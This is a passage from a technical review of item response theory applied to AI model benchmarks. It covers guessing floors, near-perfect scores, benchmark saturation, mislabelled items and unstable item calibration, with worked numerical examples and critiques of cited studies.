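Ability estimates near the floor are very sensitive to the value of c. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets c to one over the number of options, on the assumption that language models always give an answer. LOGIST, an early calibration program, could instead set it 0.05 lower to allow for attractive wrong options. In the 100-item example, lowering c from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the ability estimate from −2.64 to −1.95 for a score of 30, and from minus infinity to −2.71 for a score of 25.

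Estimating c from the data would avoid this choice, but that requires data from weak test takers, whose scores are near the floor. De Ayala illustrates this with two item curves. One has a = 0.8, b = −0.05 and c = 0.435, and the other has a = 0.56, b = −1.8 and no guessing. Between abilities of −1 and 3, the chances of success on the two curves differ by less than 0.018, so a sample without weaker test takers can hardly distinguish them. At −3, the chances are 0.48 and 0.34.

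*Item Response Theory: Some Standard Errors* (Thissen and Wainer, 1983) calculates how many people it takes to estimate c when abilities are normally distributed and known exactly. For an item with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, the standard error of c is 3.60 divided by the square root of the sample size. With 1,000 people the standard error is 0.11, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 5,200. The formula is only a rough guide for fewer than 100 test takers, but for 48 models it gives 0.52, which is too large to be useful for a parameter that must lie between 0 and 1.

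Uncertainty about the floor, c, also makes the estimate of the item's difficulty, b, less certain, because raising both together leaves the curve nearly unchanged. For an item with no guessing, estimating c instead of fixing it at zero triples the standard error of b. Thissen and Wainer concluded that plain maximum likelihood is unsuitable for the three-parameter model when accurate item parameters matter.

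A pool of AI models can have one advantage over a normal population, since it may contain many models at the floor. These models are the most useful for estimating c, even though the test cannot measure their ability. Each one adds about as much to the estimate of c as one coin toss adds to an estimate of a coin's bias. If c is 0.25, it takes 75 independent chance-level models to bring the standard error down to 0.05, while a dozen leave it at about 0.125. Variants of one base model would count for less because they are not fully independent.

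Poor estimates of c may do practical harm. Dhar and colleagues used a subset of Global MMLU items to rank models that they had left out of the calibration. The typical correlation with the full ranking was 0.78 when the item selection ignored the guessing estimates and 0.69 when it included them. This comparison shows how much the guessing estimates altered the result, but not which subset measures ability better, because the full ranking used plain accuracy.

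Sometimes no amount of data can determine the value of c. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) proved that if all items have the same discrimination, the answers do not determine ability, difficulty and guessing separately. In the 100-item example, we can set c to 0, lower every difficulty from 0 to −0.29, and add 0.25 to the exponential of every model's ability. A model at −2.64 then moves to −1.14 and keeps its 0.30 chance of success on each item. A model at minus infinity moves to −1.39 and keeps its 25% success rate, while a strong model at 2 moves only to 2.03.

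Both versions fit every possible set of answers equally well, but one places the chance-level model infinitely far below the rest and the other places it only a short distance below. The latter also compresses the bottom of the scale, which shrinks the standard error for the score of 30 from 0.98 to 0.22. The choice between them depends entirely on what the analyst assumes about guessing. That assumption may be reasonable on a test with well-designed options, but the answers alone do not support the resulting distances between weak models.

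### Likelihoods with several peaks

When items differ, weak test takers cause another problem, which Fumiko Samejima identified in 1973. In her example, which de Ayala retells, a test taker gets a harder item (a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.25) right and an easier one (a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 0) wrong. The test taker could have middling ability and have slipped on the easier item, or could have known neither answer and guessed the harder one correctly.

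The likelihood has a peak of 0.236 for the first explanation, at an ability of about −0.05. Below that ability, it dips to about 0.21 and then climbs towards 0.25 as ability falls to minus infinity. A search that starts at 0 will stop at the peak and report an ordinary ability, although the best fit is minus infinity. If the search starts low enough, it will keep moving towards minus infinity without converging. The one- and two-parameter models cannot produce more than one peak.

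Longer tests make the problem rarer. Frederic Lord found no multiple peaks in the applications he studied with at least 20 items. In *Nonunique Solutions to the Likelihood Equation for the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, Yen, Burket and Sykes (1991) examined 14 achievement tests with 20 to 50 items and found that all of them could produce response patterns with multiple peaks. Between 0 and 3.1% of real examinees had such a pattern. The rate may be higher in a pool with many chance-level models, since they get hard items right by luck and miss easy ones, but AI benchmarks tend to be much longer. Trying several starting values will usually reveal the problem, and a prior on ability keeps the estimate finite.

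### The artificial-classifier experiment of 2016

In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) gave an early account of what happens when a pool of AI systems ranges from failure to perfection. They trained 128 classifiers from 15 families, such as decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, and added seven artificial ones. Three of the artificial classifiers chose classes at random in proportion to their frequency, one always chose the most common class, one always chose the least common, one was always right and one was always wrong.

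The researchers treated each example to classify as an item and fitted a three-parameter model to the right and wrong classifications. They did this for nine data sets and presented two in detail. Cassini is an artificial set of 200 points in three classes, to which they added 10% noise. Heart-Statlog contains 270 real medical records in two classes.

The guessing parameters were unrelated to the number of classes. Four items from Cassini, which has three classes, had values of 0.18, 0.71, 0.00 and 0.05, whereas random guessing would give about a third. Estimation error probably doesn't explain the 0.71. That item's discrimination was 13.7, so its curve is almost a vertical step, and its guessing parameter is essentially the success rate of all the classifiers below the step. About seven in ten of them got the item right, probably because even a crude rule was enough.

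On average, the fitted model predicted the success rate of random guessing correctly, even though its item-level asymptotes did not represent guessing. Across all 200 items, it predicted success rates of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.36 for the three random classifiers, close to the 0.36 expected from guessing in proportion to the class frequencies of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that the asymptote parameter c is just an extra degree of freedom that helps the curves fit. They pointed out that chance is not a true floor, because the always-wrong classifier scores zero even with two classes.

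Discrimination was negative for 20 of the 200 Cassini items, exactly those with false labels added as noise. Good classifiers learned the real pattern, so they disagreed with the false labels, while poor classifiers agreed with them more often. In the heart data, which had no added noise, the items with negative discrimination tended to be records surrounded by records of the other class.

These items distorted the ability estimates, and many ordinary classifiers ranked above the one that was always right. When an item has negative discrimination, a right answer lowers the ability estimate, so the perfect classifier's estimate fell each time it matched the wrong label on a mislabelled item. The same items raised the always-wrong classifier's estimate, so it did not rank last. After the researchers removed the items with negative discrimination and refitted the model, the perfect classifier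 ranked first and the always-wrong classifier ranked last, as expected.

The incorrect ranking therefore came more from bad labels than from the range of ability, and cleaning the data fixed it. The researchers also partly defended the original ranking, arguing that a system that matches even wrong labels must be overfitting or cheating. The finding about guessing is more general because it concerns ordinary weak classifiers. They apply poor rules consistently, so they succeed far more often than chance on some items and far less often on others.

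One of their suggestions is to include random classifiers in the pool and set the zero of the ability scale at the classifiers' level. This deserves more use because it would make it obvious which systems are near chance.

### Misfit among weak models

An ability estimate summarises a model's answers well only if the model tends to succeed on easier items and fail on harder ones. Person-fit statistics check this. They take the log-likelihood of the actual answers, subtract its expected value at the estimated ability, and divide the difference by its standard deviation. A strongly negative value means the pattern of answers is unlikely for a test taker of that ability.

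Luo and colleagues calculated such a statistic for each of their 71 models on each of 11 medical topics. Unlikely patterns of answers appeared at all levels of ability but were disproportionately common among weak models, those with an estimated ability below −1 on the topic. Some weak models got at least three very hard questions right, meaning questions that fewer than 20% of models answered correctly, and most of these weak models fell below the cutoff for misfit. The researchers attribute these scattered successes to sensitivity to surface format.

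Guessing could explain much of the same result. Luo and colleagues used a two-parameter model, which makes no allowance for guessing, on multiple-choice questions. Suppose ten items with a discrimination of 1 lie four units above an AI model's ability. The two-parameter model gives less than one chance in a thousand of three or more right answers, but a random guesser with four options has a 47% chance. Refitting the data with a minimum success probability of one over the number of options would show how much misfit remains. Until that is done, the misfit may come from the choice of response curve, and a single ability scale could still be adequate.

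Their other evidence is the success rate by difficulty. Among the 15 weakest models, 11, like Mistral 7B, did steadily worse as questions became harder, so a single scale seems reasonable for them. The other four did better on some harder tier than on an easier one. The Solidity model got 9.6% of the easy questions right and 13.7% of the medium ones. This reversal could be noise, because the 4.1-point difference would have a standard error of about 3 points even if each tier contained a fifth of the 1,100 questions. The model's poor performance on easy questions is more informative, because it suggests that something other than medical knowledge determined its score.

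A lower asymptote would not fix every case of this kind, because an item's asymptote is the same for everyone who takes it. Wright (1995), in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation*, objected that only a few people benefit from lucky guesses, and that the three-parameter model hides them by applying a guessing parameter to everyone. Language models can differ even more in how they behave when they do not know the answer. One might choose at random, another might refuse, and a third might always choose option A. The third would get an item right only when the answer is A, much like the classifier in the 2016 experiment that always chose the most common class. No single value of c per item describes all three models, and the third model's ability estimate would depend on where the test writers put the right answers.

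## Ability estimates for near-perfect models

A model that answers every question correctly poses the same problem as one at the chance floor, because the test bounds its ability on only one side, in this case from below. Open-ended tasks do not help here, because guessing does not cause the problem. It is also harder to ignore than the problem at the chance floor, since most people who consult a leaderboard want to compare the strongest models.

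### Why a perfect score has no finite estimate

When a model answers every item correctly, the likelihood is the product of its success probabilities, each of which rises with ability. For the five Rasch items in the earlier example, with difficulties from −2 to 2, the chance of getting all five right is 0.30 at an ability of 2, 0.82 at 4 and 0.97 at 6. This chance keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it, so a higher ability always fits better.

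The scoring equation, Σ a(x − P) = 0, leads to the same conclusion. When every x is 1, each term is a(1 − P), which is positive at any finite ability, so the sum cannot be zero. This argument requires every discrimination to be positive, so it does not apply to the original fit in the 2016 classifier experiment, where some were negative.

Perfect scores are a minor problem in school testing. In *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, Briggs scores 1,500 students on 31 mathematics items from a Colorado state test. Maximum likelihood gave infinite estimates for the two students who got every item right and the one who got every item wrong. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Estimating Item Calibrations and Person Measures*, remove such students before calibration. Doing the same on a saturated leaderboard could remove the models that matter most. A prior or a weighted likelihood gives a finite estimate,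 but that estimate depends on the chosen correction as well as the answers.

A perfect score sets a lower limit on ability. On 100 Rasch items with a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability below 3.49 would answer all of them correctly less than 5% of the time.

### Standard errors near the top

If all L items in a Rasch test have a difficulty of 0, a model with R right answers has an estimated ability of log(R / (L − R)), the log odds of its score. Wright and Stone use this formula for the starting values of their algorithm. The information is R(L − R) / L, and the standard error is one over its square root. For a test of 100 items, this gives:

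| Items right out of 100 | Estimated ability | Standard error | Fall in ability after one more error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 95 | 2.94 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 98 | 3.89 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 100 | Infinity | Undefined | Infinite |

On a 100-question test, one more error lowers the ability estimate of a model with 99 right answers by 0.70, almost eighteen times as much as for a model with 50. Near the top, the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of errors, so a model with one error has a standard error of about 1 whether it answered 100 questions or 1,000.

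Even that standard error understates the uncertainty about how high the model's ability could be. For a score of 99, the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 2.6 to 6.6. An exact interval, based on the chance of making so few errors, runs from 2.9 to 8.3, so the data limit how weak the model could be much more tightly than how strong it could be.

The abilities for scores of 95 and 99 differ by 1.65, with a standard error of 1.10, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The raw scores lead to the same conclusion. If two equally able models made six errors between them, the split would be five to one or more uneven about 21% of the time. Under the Rasch model, the ability estimate is the total score on a different scale, so it gives no further evidence that the models differ.

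Leading models now have near-perfect scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%, a difference of about two questions. If the questions were equally difficult, the models' estimated abilities would be 3.26 and 3.01, with standard errors of 0.38 and 0.34. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a different model first, with 95.45%, and the third-place model 0.75 percentage points behind. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

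### What saturation can mean

People call a benchmark saturated when scores are near the maximum, when it has too few hard items to separate the best models, or when faulty answer keys keep even a perfect model from scoring higher. These conditions often occur together, as they may on GPQA, but each can occur alone.

A benchmark can lack items of suitable difficulty even when scores are moderate. Suppose a Rasch test has 60 items with a difficulty of −5 and 40 with a difficulty of 5. A model with an ability of −1 would get 59.0 items right on average, and one with an ability of 1 would get 60.6. At an ability of 0, the expected score is 60%, but the standard error is 1.23, larger than for a score of 99 in the table.

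*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated when those models are also near its ceiling. It found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. The saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error and converts the ratio R to exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when R is small. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, rather than the maximum possible score, so a benchmark where the top models all score 40% can count as highly saturated. The figure of 29 is therefore better evidence of poor separation between top models than of near-perfect scores.

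The index also depends on how heavily it weights the number of questions. By default, the standard error uses the square root of that number to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, so the 198 GPQA questions count as 14. For the top three GPQA scores from Artificial Analysis, this gives an index of 0.98, while using all 198 would give 0.78. When the full number was used across the 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

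Faulty grading can limit scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required function names or features that were not in the problem description. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which means that much of the remaining gap to 100% had little to do with ability.

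A score above such a limit does not necessarily mean greater ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that helped it guess an unstated requirement. Because each extra right answer raises the estimate so much near the top, memorised solutions can have a large effect there.

Very hard benchmarks have faulty answer keys too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of its problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A benchmark may need both corrected keys and harder items. For GPQA and similar tests, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) emphasizes harder items, arguing that short, text-only tasks with easily graded answers no longer challenge the best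 models.

### How one wrong answer key affects a top model

Suppose one of the 100 items with a difficulty of 0 has the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that answers this item correctly but makes one real mistake elsewhere scores 98, which gives an ability estimate of 3.89. Without the faulty item, it would score 98 out of 99, for an estimate of 4.58. The faulty key therefore lowers this model's estimate by 0.69 units, but it would lower a middling model's estimate by only about 0.02. If the model had made no real mistakes, the faulty key would lower its estimate from infinity to 4.60.

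Under the two-parameter model, a single error lowers the ability estimate more when the failed item has a higher discrimination. If one item has a discrimination of 3 and the other 99 have a discrimination of 1, a model that fails only the first item gets an estimate of 3.47, compared with 4.58 if it fails only one of the others. Mislabelled items usually get a low or negative discrimination, which limits how much an error on them lowers the estimate, but estimating that discrimination reliably requires enough strong models in the calibration. The Rasch model gives every item the same weight, so an error on a mislabelled item lowers the estimate as much as any other error.

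To measure how common such items are in older benchmarks, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from fifteen of them and checked by hand every question that at least one leading model got wrong. In 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary school maths problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, label noise explained more than half of the models' failures. This is a large effect, because removing half of a model's errors near the top of the scale raises its estimated ability by about 0.7.

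The upper asymptote, d, reduces the effect of faulty keys by allowing even the strongest models to fail an item. Without guessing, a wrong answer pulls the ability estimate down with a force of

aP(1 − P/d) / (1 − P)

which is just aP when d = 1. For a model 4.6 units above an item's difficulty, with a = 1, the force is 0.99 when d = 1 and 0.16 when d = 0.95. An unexpected failure then tells us little about the model's ability. If d falls all the way to the lower asymptote, the item's curve is flat and the item drops out of the estimate altogether.

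Human testing adopted the fourth parameter, the upper asymptote, for a similar reason. According to *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities*, Rulison and Loken observed in 2009 that early misses can lead to severe underestimates of ability, and the upper asymptote makes such misses lower the estimate less. But Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, warn that three- and four-parameter models can also affect the scores of people who neither guess nor make careless errors.

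On the 100-item test, if d is 0.98 for every item, a score of 97 gives an ability of 4.57 with a standard error of 1.72, instead of 3.48 with a standard error of 0.59. Every score of 98 or more gives an ability of infinity, because the expected score cannot exceed 98. The asymptote creates a ceiling just as guessing creates a floor, so applying it to every item makes top models harder to compare. It is more useful for a few suspect items.

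Finding the mislabelled items is harder. Land and Bikel first tried a four-parameter fit, but 12,357 of the 19,164 estimates of d were above 0.999 and 151 were below 0.001. Some estimates also depended on where the search started. They therefore fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better. GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 items with the strongest evidence to be mislabelled, compared with 72.5% when items were ranked by low discrimination in a two-parameter fit. An error that strong models share could make a correctly labelled item look mislabelled in both the response data and this check.

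Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low d can also mean that an item is ambiguous or too hard for the current top models. Vendrow and colleagues give an example of a sound item that strong models fail. Someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it" got full of ink, and the question is what "it" refers to. The answer is the coffee, but most of the models they tested, including o3-mini, got it wrong. Estimating an upper asymptote from those answers could lead us to treat a real weakness in the models as a flaw in the item. We can use the response matrix alone to find items worth checking, but someone has to read each one to decide whether the failures should count.

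### Whether item response models restore resolution

When all models answer the same items, the ability estimate from two-parameter IRT depends only on the discrimination-weighted score, so a right answer on a hard item counts no more than one on an easy item with the same discrimination. Several researchers have suggested that IRT can separate top models whose raw scores are almost the same. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, argue that it could delay saturation because hard items affect ability estimates differently from easy ones. This is plausible when models instead answer different items, as in their adaptive tests.

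In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter item response models to six safety benchmarks. They scored safe responses 1 and unsafe ones 0, so ability means a tendency to respond safely. One of the benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, has 1,000 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Of the 77 AI models tested, 67 responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability.

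To conclude that IRT reveals real differences among these models, one has to accept three premises:

1. The ability scale spreads out scores that are close together near the maximum.
2. The few failed items are sound, so each failure reflects unsafe behaviour.
3. The standard errors are small compared with the gaps between models.

The paper shows that the scale spreads out the scores, but this follows largely from the logistic formula. The log odds of 0.957 and 0.999 are 3.10 and 6.91, which are 3.8 units apart without any item parameters. Plotting the raw scores on a log odds scale would give most of the visual separation.

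Some of the recorded failures may be judging errors. A language model judged the responses to Anthropic Red Team, and Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it received the highest safety rating. A score of 0.999 means one failure in 1,000 responses. If the judge wrongly marked down 0.5% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would have about five failures, and could have two or eight by chance. Such errors could not plausibly explain the difference between one failure and 43, but they could explain most of the ranking among the safest models. The paper does not audit the failures. Its check of fit compares the predicted and observed share of safe responses to each item, and these would match even if the judge had made mistakes.

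The paper also gives no standard errors for the top models, though it includes a formula for calculating them. We can estimate these errors roughly by treating the 1,000 prompts as Rasch items with a difficulty of 0.

| Unsafe responses out of 1,000 | Safety score | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.957 | 3.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 4.60 | 0.32 |
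| 5 | 0.995 | 5.29 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 6.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.00 |

The model with 43 failures and the model with one differ by almost four standard errors, so that difference is real if the labels are right. The model with five failures and the model with one differ by 1.61 units, with a standard error of 1.10, so we cannot reliably rank them. The actual standard errors would depend on the fitted discriminations. The paper's formula also includes a standard normal prior, which keeps the standard error below 1 even for a model with no failures.

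These figures are calculated as if the item parameters were known, although the calibration data contained little information about which prompts separate the safest models. The 67 models with scores above 0.95 have at most 49 failures each, so together they have at most 3,283, or about 3.3 per prompt. The weight given to a top model's only failure may therefore depend on the responses of a few other models.

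Spagliardi and colleagues report a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between ability and safety score on every benchmark. This shows that the fit is sensible, but not that the gaps between the top models are estimated precisely, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on the size of gaps. Any formula that preserves the order of the scores would give a correlation of 1. If anything, such close agreement means that IRT adds little to the ranking.

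Their tests with fewer prompts are more informative. For ten models left out of the calibration on Anthropic Red Team, the ranking from 51 prompts chosen adaptively for each model correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the full set. Since most of the 77 models were near the ceiling, a typical group of ten must have been too, so the method can recover much of the order among high scorers with few prompts. But the full ranking was based on raw scores that include the same 51 prompts and any judging errors on them. A better test of precision would be to split the 1,000 prompts into two random halves, estimate abilities separately on each, and see whether the gaps among the 67 models appear in both.

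Information about how models solve a task can sometimes distinguish them when their scores cannot. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this with transcripts, the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use. The researchers kept only correct solutions to items that the three best earlier models had all solved, so scores could not distinguish the models. A language model then compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers used its judgments to predict ability on harder items. For 16 newer models, the squared prediction error was about a fifth of what it would have been if every model were assigned the earlier models' average ability. In maths and science, however, the tests covered five half-year periods from early 2024 to early 2026, and the method did no better than that simple guess in four of ten cases. Judge models from late 2024 also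 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

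## Item parameters estimated from few and widely spread models

An item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on which models pass it, just as a model's estimated ability depends on which items it passes, so items have boundary cases too. If every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty is minus infinity. If all the strong models pass it and all the weak ones fail, its estimated discrimination is infinite. These cases are more common among items than among models because a model typically answers hundreds or thousands of items, while an item may have answers from only fifty or two hundred models.

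### How separation arises

Suppose we know that ten models have an ability of exactly −3 and ten have an ability of exactly +3. All the strong models pass an item and all the weak ones fail it. The table gives the likelihood of those twenty answers under the two-parameter model.

| Discrimination | Likelihood with a difficulty of 0 | Likelihood with a difficulty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.041 |
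| 2 | 0.952 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.615 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both columns rise towards 1, the highest value a likelihood can have, and so would a column for any other difficulty between −3 and +3. The best-fitting curve is a vertical step, which can be anywhere in that gap. This is called separation. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain, the fit keeps improving as the logistic curve gets closer to a step, so the estimate of discrimination never converges. Any finite value the software reports comes from a prior, a cap or the point at which the program stopped searching.

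An ordinary item, with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, has a 38% chance of producing exactly this pattern (first row of the table). The estimate is also infinite if only one cluster is unanimous. For example, if one weak model passes the item along with all ten strong ones, the best curve goes through 10% at an ability of −3 and then rises vertically. Counting those cases, the ordinary item has an 85% chance of getting an infinite discrimination estimate. If two of the twenty answers are exceptions, one in each cluster, the estimate is 0.73.

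The gap between the clusters contributes more to infinite discrimination estimates than the range of ability does. If 21 models covered the same range evenly, with three at each whole number from −3 to +3, the ordinary item would get an infinite estimate only about 7% of the time. Adding models to the two clusters is less reliable than spreading them evenly. With a hundred models in each cluster, the chance falls to 1.5% for the ordinary item but is still 95% for an item with a discrimination of 2.

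Researchers can fill the gap by training models of intermediate ability. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, trained 1,000 small neural networks for each of two language tasks. They varied the amount of training data and corrupted some of the labels so that the networks ranged from poor to very good. But the item difficulties estimated from these networks had rank correlations of only 0.33 to 0.50 with those from human answers to the same items, so difficulties from models built for calibration may not hold for the test takers being measured.

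### Steep items that measure nobody

Separation is especially harmful when an evaluator uses the fitted parameters to choose items for a shorter test. An item's information peaks at a²/4, where a is its discrimination, so an item with an estimated discrimination of 10 seems to be worth a hundred items with a discrimination of 1, even though its peak lies in the gap, where there are no models. If the item's difficulty is 0, it provides almost no information about a model at −3 or +3.

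*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives what looks like a real example. The researchers collected the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong, and four much weaker ones were included because strong models alone might have hidden differences in discrimination. On the 400 items selected for the highest estimated discrimination, the variance in scores was 0.184 across all 12 models but 0.0000 among the strong models alone. The selected items separated the strong models from the weak ones, a difference that was already obvious, but could hardly tell one strong model from another.

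A set of 1,000 items chosen by Fisher information ranked the strong models almost as human raters did in public comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.24 for all 41,871 items. The reported correlations imply that this comparison used seven strong models, so the chosen items put 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order as the raters did, while the full set put 13 in that order. A random ordering would match at least 20 pairs only about 0.1% of the time. The fitted parameters therefore contained useful information despite the small number of models, although the selection was not tested on models outside the calibration. A simpler rule, such as keeping the items that about half of the strong models fail, might have worked too.

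### Items that every model passes or fails

If every model passes an item, lowering its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to minus infinity, and it goes to plus infinity if every model fails. Such items don't help to compare the models in the pool, because each adds the same amount to every model's score, so most analysts drop them before calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 safety items, either for this reason or because the items had no valid answers. Which items must be dropped depends on the pool. For an analysis of 134 of their 192 models, they dropped another twelve items because those 134 models either all passed or all failed each one.

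Dropping unanimous items leaves the order of the current models unchanged but changes their scores. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, where no run resolved 27 of the 500 tasks, the best run scores 79.2% on the full set and 83.7% on the remaining 473. The larger problem is that the reduced test may fail to separate future agents. Suppose two agents each resolve all 473 tasks, and one also resolves 20 of the other 27. Both have perfect scores on the calibrated items because the tasks that distinguish them were dropped. Some of the 27 may be impossible because of faulty grading, but those tasks can't be identified from the response matrix.

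On a safety benchmark, an item that every model passes can also be worth keeping, because a new model that fails it would be worse in that respect than all the earlier models. A sensible compromise is to calibrate without the items that all models passed or all failed, but keep giving those items to new models.

Another option is to assume that the difficulties follow a normal distribution, as Bulut's main model does. The 27 unresolved tasks can then stay in the analysis with finite difficulties. Without task features in the model, however, all 27 get the same difficulty, because their rows of answers are identical. This shared difficulty depends on the assumed distribution and the count of failures, and it doesn't show which tasks are closest to being solved.

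Difficulty estimates for nearly unanimous items are little better. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is more than 1 logit if only one model fails the item, however many models pass it. The reason is the same as for a model with a single error, with models and items exchanged.

### A split-half test of discrimination

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether estimates of an item's discrimination stay similar when they come from different models. They randomly split their pool of AI models into two halves, fitted a two-parameter model to each, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Averaged over ten random splits, these items' discrimination in the second half was 28% of its value in the first on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both benchmarks of harmful requests.

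Much of the loss comes from selecting the items with the highest estimates. In any noisy list, these items tend to have errors that raised their estimates as well as high true values, and separated items rank at the top. Those errors don't carry over to a second group of models. The overestimate of more than three times therefore applies to the most extreme items, and not necessarily to every discrimination in the fit.

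However, short tests use the extreme items. Near its peak, an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination. If all 25 AdvBench items lost the same share of their discrimination, a test made from them would provide about 8% of the information expected at the items' own difficulties, and its standard errors would be about 3.6 times as large as the first calibration implied.

When the researchers added priors that discourage extreme discriminations and difficulties, the share kept rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This large gain in stability does not by itself show that the estimates are accurate. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would raise the share to 100% and leave no basis for selecting items. The researchers report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests that the priors were not that strong. The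 halves also contained models from the same families, so the figures probably overstate how well the items would do with unrelated models.

Difficulty is much easier to estimate. When Paquin and Jain estimated MMLU difficulties separately from two random halves of 500 models each, the estimates correlated at 0.992. Lalor and colleagues split 1,000 human test takers in half and found rank correlations between the two sets of Rasch difficulties of 0.992 for one task and 0.987 for the other. People and AI models gave almost the same result with 500 test takers per half, so sample size seems to matter more here than whether the test takers are human. The halves in the safety study had at most 96 models each.

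### Richer models on the same data

Each extra parameter per item makes the shortage of AI models a bigger problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared fits with one to four parameters per item on each benchmark. The four-parameter model includes the three-parameter model as a special case, so its maximum likelihood cannot be lower. On several benchmarks the fitted likelihood was lower, so the search for the maximum had failed. The four-parameter fit to the largest benchmark had to estimate more than 5,000 parameters from about 170 AI models. Without priors, even the two-parameter fits reached the iteration limit on most benchmarks.

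The evidence for giving items different discriminations at all is mixed. A likelihood-ratio test rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. But the Rasch model had the better Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter, on seven of the eight. The researchers discount the BIC because it adds a penalty of about five points for each of several hundred discriminations, and because the fitted discriminations within a benchmark differ by roughly a factor of ten.

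Noise and separation could also produce a factor of ten, which weakens their second reason. The p-values have a similar problem, because they come from a theory that assumes many more test takers than parameters, and because a separated item improves the fit of the two-parameter model whatever its true discrimination. Discriminations almost certainly differ somewhat. One could estimate how much of the improvement is noise by simulating answers from the fitted Rasch model, where all discriminations are equal, and seeing how large the test statistic gets.

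### The simulation by Jiang and colleagues

Real benchmarks have no known true parameters to compare the estimates with, so the main evidence on estimation methods comes from simulation. Jiang and colleagues generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models, then estimated the parameters from them using marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. Across 18,000 conditions, they examined whether each method could finish, how well it scaled to larger matrices, and how trustworthy its model rankings, predicted scores and item parameters were.

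No method was reliable in every setting. Classical estimators, which would include marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable estimators could still run, but they had the problems with small or non-normal pools mentioned earlier. An evaluator with a large benchmark and a small pool of models may therefore find the classical estimators infeasible and the scalable ones inaccurate.

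The simulated conditions were also easier than real data in at least one respect, because the answers followed an IRT model exactly, which real answers seldom do. But the item parameters came from fits to real benchmarks. If separation had inflated some of the discriminations in those fits, the simulated items would be steeper than real ones, and separation would be too common in the simulation.

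### Marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo

Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of ability and then refits each item. Separation causes problems in the refitting step because a separated item has no best-fitting curve.

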